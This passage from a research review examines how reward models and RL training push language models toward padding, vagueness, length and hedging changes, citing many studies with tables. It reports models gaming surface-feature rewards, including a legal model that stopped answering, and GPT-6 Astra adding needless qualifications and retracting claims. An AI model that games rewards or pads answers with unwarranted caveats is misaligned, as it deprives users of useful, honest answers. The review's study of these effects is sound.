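Copy A in that experiment, which gets one overall score per answer, could also learn to pad its answers. Its reward model might overrate length or vagueness, and its training algorithm might lengthen answers regardless of how the reward model scores length. Researchers who find padding in a model trained on sentence scores need to rule out these causes before attributing it to the scores.

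### Preference for length

Chatbots tend to write longer answers after training on people's preferences. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement from such training came from length alone. They used PPO, with one score per answer, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has machine-generated preferences between conversational replies.

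They first sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain remained, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

1 − |length ÷ L − 1|

L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token answer therefore scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, whatever they contain. In the table, lengths are in tokens, and win rates are against the model before PPO.

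| Dataset | Length before | Length, reward model | Win rate, reward model | Length, formula | Win rate, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 58% | 118 | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 58% | 252 | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 63% | 98 | 64% |

The formula did about as well as the learned reward models. The language models that judged the answers may favor length, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model gave even longer texts, at 141 tokens, and these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty pushed the model to fill the extra space with description instead of repetition.

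Much of the added length was probably filler. Rescaling the WebGPT rewards during training shortened the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time. The reward model seems to have been the main source of the problem, because its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing its training data by length removed the correlation but reduced its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

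Newer reward models vary more. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models with human judges on pairs of shorter and longer answers to the same questions. The reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, and people chose it 34% of the time.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that some developers have since overcorrected. They tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a wrong answer, a short right answer averaging 171 words and a long right answer averaging 477. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project favored the long version. Several newer ones, trained on data chosen to remove this preference, penalized it, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. Training a policy on such a reward model would favor brevity even when an explanation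 needs more space.

Fein and colleagues corrected both kinds of error without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately for wordy and concise right answers, took the difference as a "verbosity" direction, and removed that component before the model computed its score. On a broad set of answers, the older model's correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When they used each of the five reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to general prompts, the correction improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of them. Average accuracy on a standard reward-model benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

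### Preference for vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer vague answers, which they define as answers that make many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. If a user asks about the benefits of exercise, a specific answer might explain that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. A vague answer would mention weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them.

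To build each test pair, they had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to be more general, and then rewrite the general version to be more concrete at about the same length. The test compares only the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should appear in both. They used the same method for length, list formatting, jargon and agreement with the user.

Three people judged 100 pairs for each of the five features, and the majority decided. The vagueness questions were about language processing research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They agreed with each other more often than the judges of any other feature did, but they also knew what the study was about.

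The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than 50% of the vagueness pairs, which is worse than chance. Across all five features, disagreement averaged 39.4%. The correlation between a feature's presence and the choices made, also averaged over the five features, was +0.36 for one strong reward model and −0.12 for people. These averages don't show how strongly vagueness alone affected either.

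One pair of answers responded to a question about how researchers have studied clarifying questions. The concrete answer discussed specific kinds of model, including BERT and GPT. The vague one had eight headings, such as "Diverse Applications" and "Ongoing Challenges", with little under each. People preferred the concrete answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher.

That example also shows a weakness in the test. GPT-4o was instructed to make the vague version an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and touches on a wider range of topics, so the reward models may have favored breadth, or the headings, as much as vagueness. In the separate formatting test, they chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people mostly made the same choice.

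Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the people who label training data penalize vague statements less because they are harder to falsify, but they didn't test this conjecture. If it's right, whole-answer preferences reward vagueness for the same reason claim checking does. Researchers could test it by asking people to compare a vague answer with a specific one that either does or doesn't contain an error. If the conjecture holds, an obvious error should shift preferences toward the vague answer more than a subtle one.

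Training weakened the preference. The researchers took pairs from the reward models' training data in which neither answer was vague, made the rejected answer vaguer, and trained the models to keep preferring the other answer. With 1,000 such pairs, disagreement over vagueness fell by about 23 percentage points, and scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. The same approach lowered disagreement over length by only 3.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

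These results show which answers the scorers favor, but they don't show that a chatbot trained on those scores became vague. They also matter for interpreting the earlier experiments, many of which use language models to calculate win rates. GPT-4o and two other language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges also favored vague answers more than people did. Where a fact-checking reward made answers more general, a win rate from such a judge may understate the loss in quality.

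### Length effects of the training algorithm

Training can make answers longer even when every answer gets the same reward. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) showed this with PPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in many attempts, so every answer got a reward of −0.5. As training went on, answers grew longer and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, went down.

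Their explanation starts with how PPO passes the final reward back to earlier tokens. The reward shrinks by a factor λ for each token it travels, and λ is often 0.95. A token 50 places from the end then gets about 8% of the reward. Adding up these shares gives a total of at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 20 times the reward, however long the answer is. PPO then divides by the number of tokens, T. If λ is below 1, the average loss is therefore roughly proportional to

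−R ÷ (T × (1 − λ))

where R is the final reward minus the value network's last estimate of it. The table assumes that this estimate is zero.

| Answer length | Loss if the reward is −0.5 | Loss if the reward is +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.001 | −0.001 |

Because training minimizes the loss, it favors longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right. It penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less, on average, than each token of a short wrong answer.

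The theorem also has an error term, which depends on how much the value network's estimates change from one token to the next. When λ is 0.95 and the largest change is ε, the error can be up to 20ε, and it doesn't shrink as the answer grows. At 10,000 tokens, changes of only 0.00005 could cancel the effect. The theorem compares the loss for answers of different lengths but doesn't prove that training will move from one length to another. The run on unsolvable problems supports that step, but it involved one small model and four problems.

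This effect could work against the tendency of a plain sum of penalties to favor short answers. If PPO receives that sum as one negative reward at the end, a longer answer has a larger total penalty but spreads it over more tokens. The theorem assumes a single reward at the end, so it doesn't cover penalties given after each sentence.

GRPO behaves differently because a reward that is the same for every answer in a group has no effect. When Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on unsolvable problems, only the drift penalty still affected the model, and its shortest answers became shorter.

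When answers in a group get different rewards, GRPO can still lengthen the wrong ones, and researchers disagree about why. Liu et al., who proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO in 2025, blame the step where GRPO divides each answer's loss by its length. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, meaning their rewards are one standard deviation below the group's average. If one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token gets −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. The long answer's tokens lose less probability, so Dr. GRPO removes the division.

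Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer answer also has more tokens, so both answers in this example total −1. They argue instead that training on a below-average answer makes all its tokens less likely, including the one that ends it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point. Training on an above-average answer has the opposite effect.

The two explanations are compatible. Every group with differing rewards contains some above-average answers, which encourage stopping, so the end token's effect depends on where the better and worse answers stop. Fatemi and colleagues also prove that the shorter of two equally rewarded right answers usually gets the stronger push, because GRPO divides by length.

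In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) blame long answers on the combination of this length scaling and equal credit for every token. They argue that length penalties leave this cause in place. If they are right, giving different credit to different sentences could shorten answers, whereas critics of dense feedback fear it would lengthen them. But all three groups studied reasoning problems with checkable answers, where extra length usually means more working, so their results are weak evidence about caveats in an essay.

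### Rewards for surface features

Rewarding features that merely accompany good answers can produce both padding and evasion. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, October 2026) reports an extreme case. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward did not depend on whether the model answered correctly, or answered at all.

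The reward rose steadily during training. The next table shows results on 320 test questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it gave one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Overall accuracy fell because the model stopped giving answers. It was no better than guessing to begin with, and its higher accuracy on the questions it still answered is based on only about 35 responses. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right.

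Sahoo and Shenk describe the model as noncommittal, but they can't tell whether it learned to avoid commitment or ran out of room to answer. The prompt required the answer to come last, and the software cut off responses at 256 tokens. The length reward kept rising up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so the model wrote up to the limit and the cutoff often removed the final line. Running the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations, but they leave that for later work.

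They also offer a proof that never answering is optimal under this reward. It assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer. But then the two responses earn equal rewards, so the reward doesn't favor leaving the answer out. Leaving it out scores higher only if the answer takes up space that could hold something else, or if responses with answers tend to be shorter. The basic flaw was that the reward gave nothing for answering, and a few points for a correct answer might have fixed it.

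### How scorers treat hedges

Preference training usually discourages explicit hedges, even when it encourages length. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave the OpenAssistant reward model questions about capital cities with differently phrased replies. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure it's" scored 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the standard formula for turning scores into preferences, these averages imply that people would choose a plain statement over a hedge 99.7% of the time.

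In the data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People disliked hedges only slightly, but the reward model apparently learned to penalize them heavily.

Readers can lose useful information as a result. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Dropping a warranted hedge therefore makes an answer sound certain, even if the model never says it is.

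Language models used as judges have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduces EMBER, a test that adds hedges to answers without changing whether the answers are correct. The judges in the table evaluated GPT-4's answers and had a reference answer to check them against.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
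|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |

The smaller judge took hedges as a sign that an answer was wrong, so it rejected more wrong answers but also about half of the right ones. The larger judge was much less affected. In another test, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers made judges switch their preference to a weaker model's answers in over 30% of cases. Human judges based their verdicts on whether an answer was correct. This needn't conflict with the slight human bias that Zhou and colleagues found, since their data recorded which answer people preferred overall.

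Later tests found the same bias in other reward models. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model tested gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, though to varying degrees. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers, the accuracy of their five reward models dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged.

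They reduced this bias in the same way as the length bias, by removing an "uncertainty" direction from the model's activations. A related correction for stated confidence was harder to tune. For one reward model, it raised the correlation between the confidence level the model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength version left it unchanged.

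A length penalty might worsen the bias against hedges. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such a penalty removes hedging in particular, because hedges add words and reward models already score them lower. The paper does not test this link directly, and its experiment covers one dataset, one reward model and one trained model. Still, a developer who penalizes length to remove filler should check that the model keeps hedging where it is warranted.

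These biases help narrow down the cause when a model's style changes. If a model is trained on both sentence penalties and a preference reward and its answers become longer or vaguer, either could be responsible. If it starts writing "I'm not sure" more often, the preference reward is a less likely cause, because most of the reward models tested would discourage this.

However, that inference depends on the preference data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (October 2026) described how training for politeness can change a reward model's response to hedges. As a comparison for their study of harmful advice, they trained a reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer marked as better. The politer answers happened to be 29% longer and contain 37% more hedging words.

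On a separate set of answers, the correlation between the reward model's preferences and the difference in hedging words rose from 0.07 to 0.26, although nobody had told the model to favor hedges. The change may partly reflect length, since longer answers have room for more hedging words. Puri and Prakash report it only as a side check. The starting correlation was slightly positive even though Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model penalized answers beginning with "I'm not entirely sure". An opening disclaimer on a factual answer seems to lower the reward far more than an occasional "may" or "often" in a page of advice.

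The politer answers also tended to be less specific. In one pair, someone asks about getting headaches every afternoon at work. Both answers suggest drinking water, taking breaks and seeing a doctor if the headaches continue. The answer marked as better opens with sympathy but omits the two likely causes that the other names, caffeine withdrawal and eye strain.

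## Hedging, caveats and padding in released models

Complaints about hedging and padding go back to the first popular chatbots. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra list verbosity, self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging among ChatGPT's faults. They cite a 2023 talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which he described this kind of training as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

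Lambert and Calandra blame reward models that overvalue phrases of no use to the reader, such as safety warnings. Training then makes those phrases more common. Lambert's course slides similarly list hedging and repetition as examples of uninformative answers from over-trained models. These accounts concern feedback on whole answers and give no figures for how often the faults occur.

### Base models compared with tuned models

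A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers tune it into a chatbot, usually with example answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Comparing the two versions shows what the tuning as a whole changed, but not which part of the tuning caused the change.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, including news, fiction, academic papers and podcasts. Four of the models were base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, and the others were GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Each model had to write 500 more words in the same style. The researchers then compared the result with what the human author wrote next, using a program that counted 66 features of grammar and style.

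The base models used most features about as often as people did. The tuned models used participial clauses, as in "the river winds south, passing three villages", at two to five times the human rate. They used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. A simple classifier could tell human texts from base Llama texts only about 75% of the time, but it was much better at telling human texts from the tuned models' texts.

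The results on hedging are less clear. Both GPT-4o models used softening words such as "barely" and "nearly" more than people did, while all four Llama models, both base and tuned, used them less. The difference is between developers, not between base and tuned models. Reinhart and colleagues also found fewer phrases that show how sure the writer is. Such phrases can express confidence or doubt, so having fewer of them doesn't make a text more or less cautious.

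Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison of single words. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each version write the rest. Each produced more than two million words. The table shows uses per million words.

| Word | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
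| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and all but one of them more often than the human authors. "Generalizability" often appears in sentences about a study's limits, so part of its rise may come from added caveats. But Juzek and Ward counted words without examining how the model used them.

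They then tested whether preference training could be the cause. They had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts, then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of the overused words. Recruits from countries where developers often hire raters chose between the two versions, and picked the one with more overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. A preference that small could still matter, since training applies it repeatedly.

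The word "nuanced" doesn't fit this explanation. Its use had risen the most of any word, but raters chose the wordier-sounding version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Juzek and Ward suspect that the word stood out and put people off. They acknowledge that the two Llama versions differ in more than preference training, because Meta had also trained the tuned one to follow instructions, use tools and behave safely.

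Tuning can also weaken a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares essays by the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version used four long dashes in about 8,200 words, while the tuned version used none in about 9,200. Headings, lists and similar formatting marks fell from 28 to 5. The test was small, with ten essay topics and one model, but it suggests that tuning doesn't always exaggerate a style.

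The settings used to generate text also matter. One is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo did very well on one measure at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0. A base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall.

The most recent comparison suggests that some hard-to-read wording comes from the later stages of training. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) compares model-written text with a copy machine-translated into Japanese and back, which keeps the content but changes the wording. Most leading models overused constructions that slow readers down, such as unusual word pairs and verbs made from nouns. This overuse was small or absent in the base version of Olmo, an open model, but as large in its reasoning version,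 Olmo Think, as in the leading models. These constructions aren't hedges, but they make text harder to read without adding information.

### Hedges in edited and generated prose

Models differ widely in how they change hedging when they edit other people's writing. In *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026), four models polished argumentative essays by second-language writers. The originals scored 7.97 for hedge frequency. Gemini 1.5 cut this to 3.98, while DeepSeek v3.2 raised it slightly, to 8.68. Gemini also cut emphatic words such as "clearly", so it made the essays flatter and not simply more confident.

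Other studies measure features that only resemble hedging. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models use more negations and adverbial clauses than scientists do, which suggests that models qualify their sentences more. Model-written text also contains fewer dates. The study links this to references, which models produce less often and tend to remove when they edit, so the missing dates may not indicate vagueness.

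*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that when revising essays, three models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 57–90% more adjectives. Cutting first-person pronouns also removes phrases like "I think" and "in my experience", so an essay can lose honest signs of doubt.

There is also some evidence of stock phrasing. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in a large collection of model-written text and 870 in its human-written counterpart. The phrase suits filler because a claim like "one of the most famous mountains" is nearly always safe to make. These are total counts, so they are comparable only if the two collections are about the same size.

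Newer models aren't necessarily closer to human prose. According to *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), tuned models from 2025 wrote longer sentences than older models or news reporters, and used a narrower range of words and grammar. Longer sentences can contain more qualifications or more facts, so length alone doesn't show that a model hedges more.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that medical disclaimers became less common over time. If training had made chatbots steadily more cautious, we'd expect to see it in medical advice. They asked every model 500 questions that patients commonly ask online, three times each. An answer counted as having a disclaimer if it included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to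 give medical advice.

| Models released in | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave no disclaimers. The steady decline in the averages is partly due to which models were in each group. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If that year's nine models count equally, it accounts for more than six percentage points of their 7.5% average. Most of the 2024 models were already close to zero.

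Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Their results for individual models don't support the 2025 figure. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging it with the other three models from 2025 gives about 10%, which would still be a fall, but a much smaller one.

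The definition is also narrow. Advice to see a doctor didn't count, so a model could have replaced "I am not a doctor" with "please consult your doctor" and kept as many caveats. The study shows the decline of one stock phrase more clearly than a decline in caution overall. It also can't show why the phrase declined, since the developers haven't said what they changed. More accurate image models gave fewer disclaimers, but newer models tend to be more accurate, and some other change in them could have removed the disclaimers.

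### Wrong answers without a hedge

Current models still state many errors without hedging. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models in May 2026 on 142 factual questions. Each question had a clear version and one missing a key detail, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?", which leaves out the name Geronimo. Two people marked whether each answer contained hedges such as "I think" or "might".

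About 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models hedged more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, but the difference is too small to be much use to a reader. If you picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed from the wording which was wrong, you would be correct about 56% of the time.

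Removing the key detail gave the models a good reason to express doubt. They asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases. When they answered, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, yet they hedged wrong answers only slightly more often (27% compared with 22%), a difference that could be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only about 6% of the answers they attempted.

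The instructions called for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Hedging was also hard to code at first. The two raters' agreement on it was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and rose to 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again.

Sadi and colleagues also found that small changes in a prompt can greatly alter the length of the answer. Answers to medical questions were about 45% longer when the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher than when the user gave no identity. Claiming expertise didn't reduce the number of safety caveats.

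### Defensive writing in recent GPT models

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a recent family of models adds needless qualifications. The researchers took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers published before ChatGPT, so that no chatbot had influenced the originals. They then had twelve models revise each paragraph to hold up under peer review.

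Another language model checked every sentence for what the researchers call ungrounded qualifications, which limit or question a claim without support in the text the model was given. It also recorded whether the revision kept, softened or retracted each of the authors' claims. The table covers some of the models.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words, results | Same, discussion | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
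|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.04 | 0.00 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.00 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.30 | 1.32 | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.04 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6 Astra added about one such qualification for every 77 words. In one of the papers, readability scores confirmed that summaries from the journal eLife simplify more, but the model wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

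The number of qualifications depended heavily on the request. When asked only to polish text, none of the twelve models added any. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review, GPT-6 Astra still added about 80% as many as it did for peer review. The largest increase came when the model was asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. If training had made hedging more common everywhere, we would expect some in the polished text too.

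Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students compared claims from GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. Of 48 claims the model had changed, both students considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. A smaller share of the added qualifications was justified. Of 60 from three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Redundant qualifications are true, but they are close to filler because a careful reader learns nothing from them.

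Liao and colleagues then had two language models review the paragraphs. Deleting only the qualifications lowered the reviewers' overall scores by 0.82 points out of 10 and their soundness scores by 1.12. The deletions also shortened the paragraphs, and larger cuts lowered scores more, so lost content may explain part of the drop. Four PhD students, by contrast, found versions that GPT-6 Astra had revised for reviewers' concerns harder to read than versions it had polished. Their rating of how certain the authors seemed was also lower for the revised versions, at 3.38 out of 5 compared with 4.35.

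These reviewers gave each paragraph one set of scores. A model trained with such scores as a reward could learn to add qualifications even with no sentence-level penalty. A checker that marked down each unsupported sentence could teach the same habit. Liao and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of training is responsible. The GPT versions also ran with different reasoning settings, so training may not be the only cause of the trend across versions.

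### Emotional language in summaries

Preference training may also make text more neutral in tone. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarize Reddit posts and news articles removed emotional language, and attributes this to the models favoring "low-risk" words. Each summary received one score or was used in one comparison, so the study covers feedback on whole answers.

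They measured sentiment variance, which is how much a classifier's ratings of emotional tone vary across summaries. Lower variance suggests more summaries are neutral, though variance would also fall if all the summaries became equally cheerful. In the table, β is the strength of the drift penalty, which DPO applies indirectly.

| Training | β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 0.210 | – |
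| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The variance fell in every run. In a small check with 50 pairs of summaries, three people also found the trained model's summaries more neutral. These results are some evidence that the tone changed, although the paper's headline figure for PPO, a fall of 30–40%, doesn't match any of the three runs.

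The explanation is much weaker. Krasitskii and colleagues blame the drift penalty, which they say accounts for about 82% of the pressure against emotional words. But their results table splits the effect of each part of the training objective into positive and negative shares that add up to 100%, so the 82% is the negative share of the drift penalty's own effect. The negative shares are 58% for the reward model and 75% for another part of PPO, and none of these figures shows which part mattered most.

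The effect of β is also puzzling. A stronger pull towards the original model should keep the summaries closer to the original variance of 0.210, but in these runs it moved them further away. The paper doesn't explain why.

The researchers also didn't measure risk. They suggest that emotional words make rewards more variable, but PPO maximizes average reward, so variability alone wouldn't discourage those words. Emotional words would have to receive lower rewards on average, perhaps because raters disagree about them, and the paper doesn't test this. It doesn't count hedges either, and a summary can omit "deeply concerning" without adding "may" or "possibly" to its factual claims.

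### What developers disclose

Developers have reasons to avoid both adding needless caveats, which makes an answer less helpful, and leaving out warranted ones, which makes it less honest. Anthropic writes in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) that it wants a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It says that Claude uses the document to write training examples and rank possible responses, and that these examples and rankings help train later versions. Written principles can therefore shape a model's style through whole-answer comparisons, and changing the document might change how often the model hedges even if every other reward stayed the same.

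Public descriptions of training are usually too general to show whether any reward applied to single sentences or how a scorer treated hedges. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, mentions human preference data and "novel reinforcement learning techniques". Reinhart and colleagues say they can't identify the cause of the patterns they found in Llama and GPT-4o more precisely because the developers haven't documented their tuning.

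Training data, reward models, safety training and system prompts also change between releases. If a new model adds more caveats than the last one, several changes could have produced similar text. Its developer might have penalized false sentences more heavily, hired more cautious raters, switched to a reward model that scores long or vague answers higher, or trained the model to express uncertainty.

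Researchers sometimes fill this gap with a plausible guess. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the overuse of emphatic self-correction, as in "not a setback but a lesson", and says preference training is probably the decisive cause. It acknowledges that this is an inference, because the study compares people with tuned models and doesn't include a base model, which would show what tuning changed.
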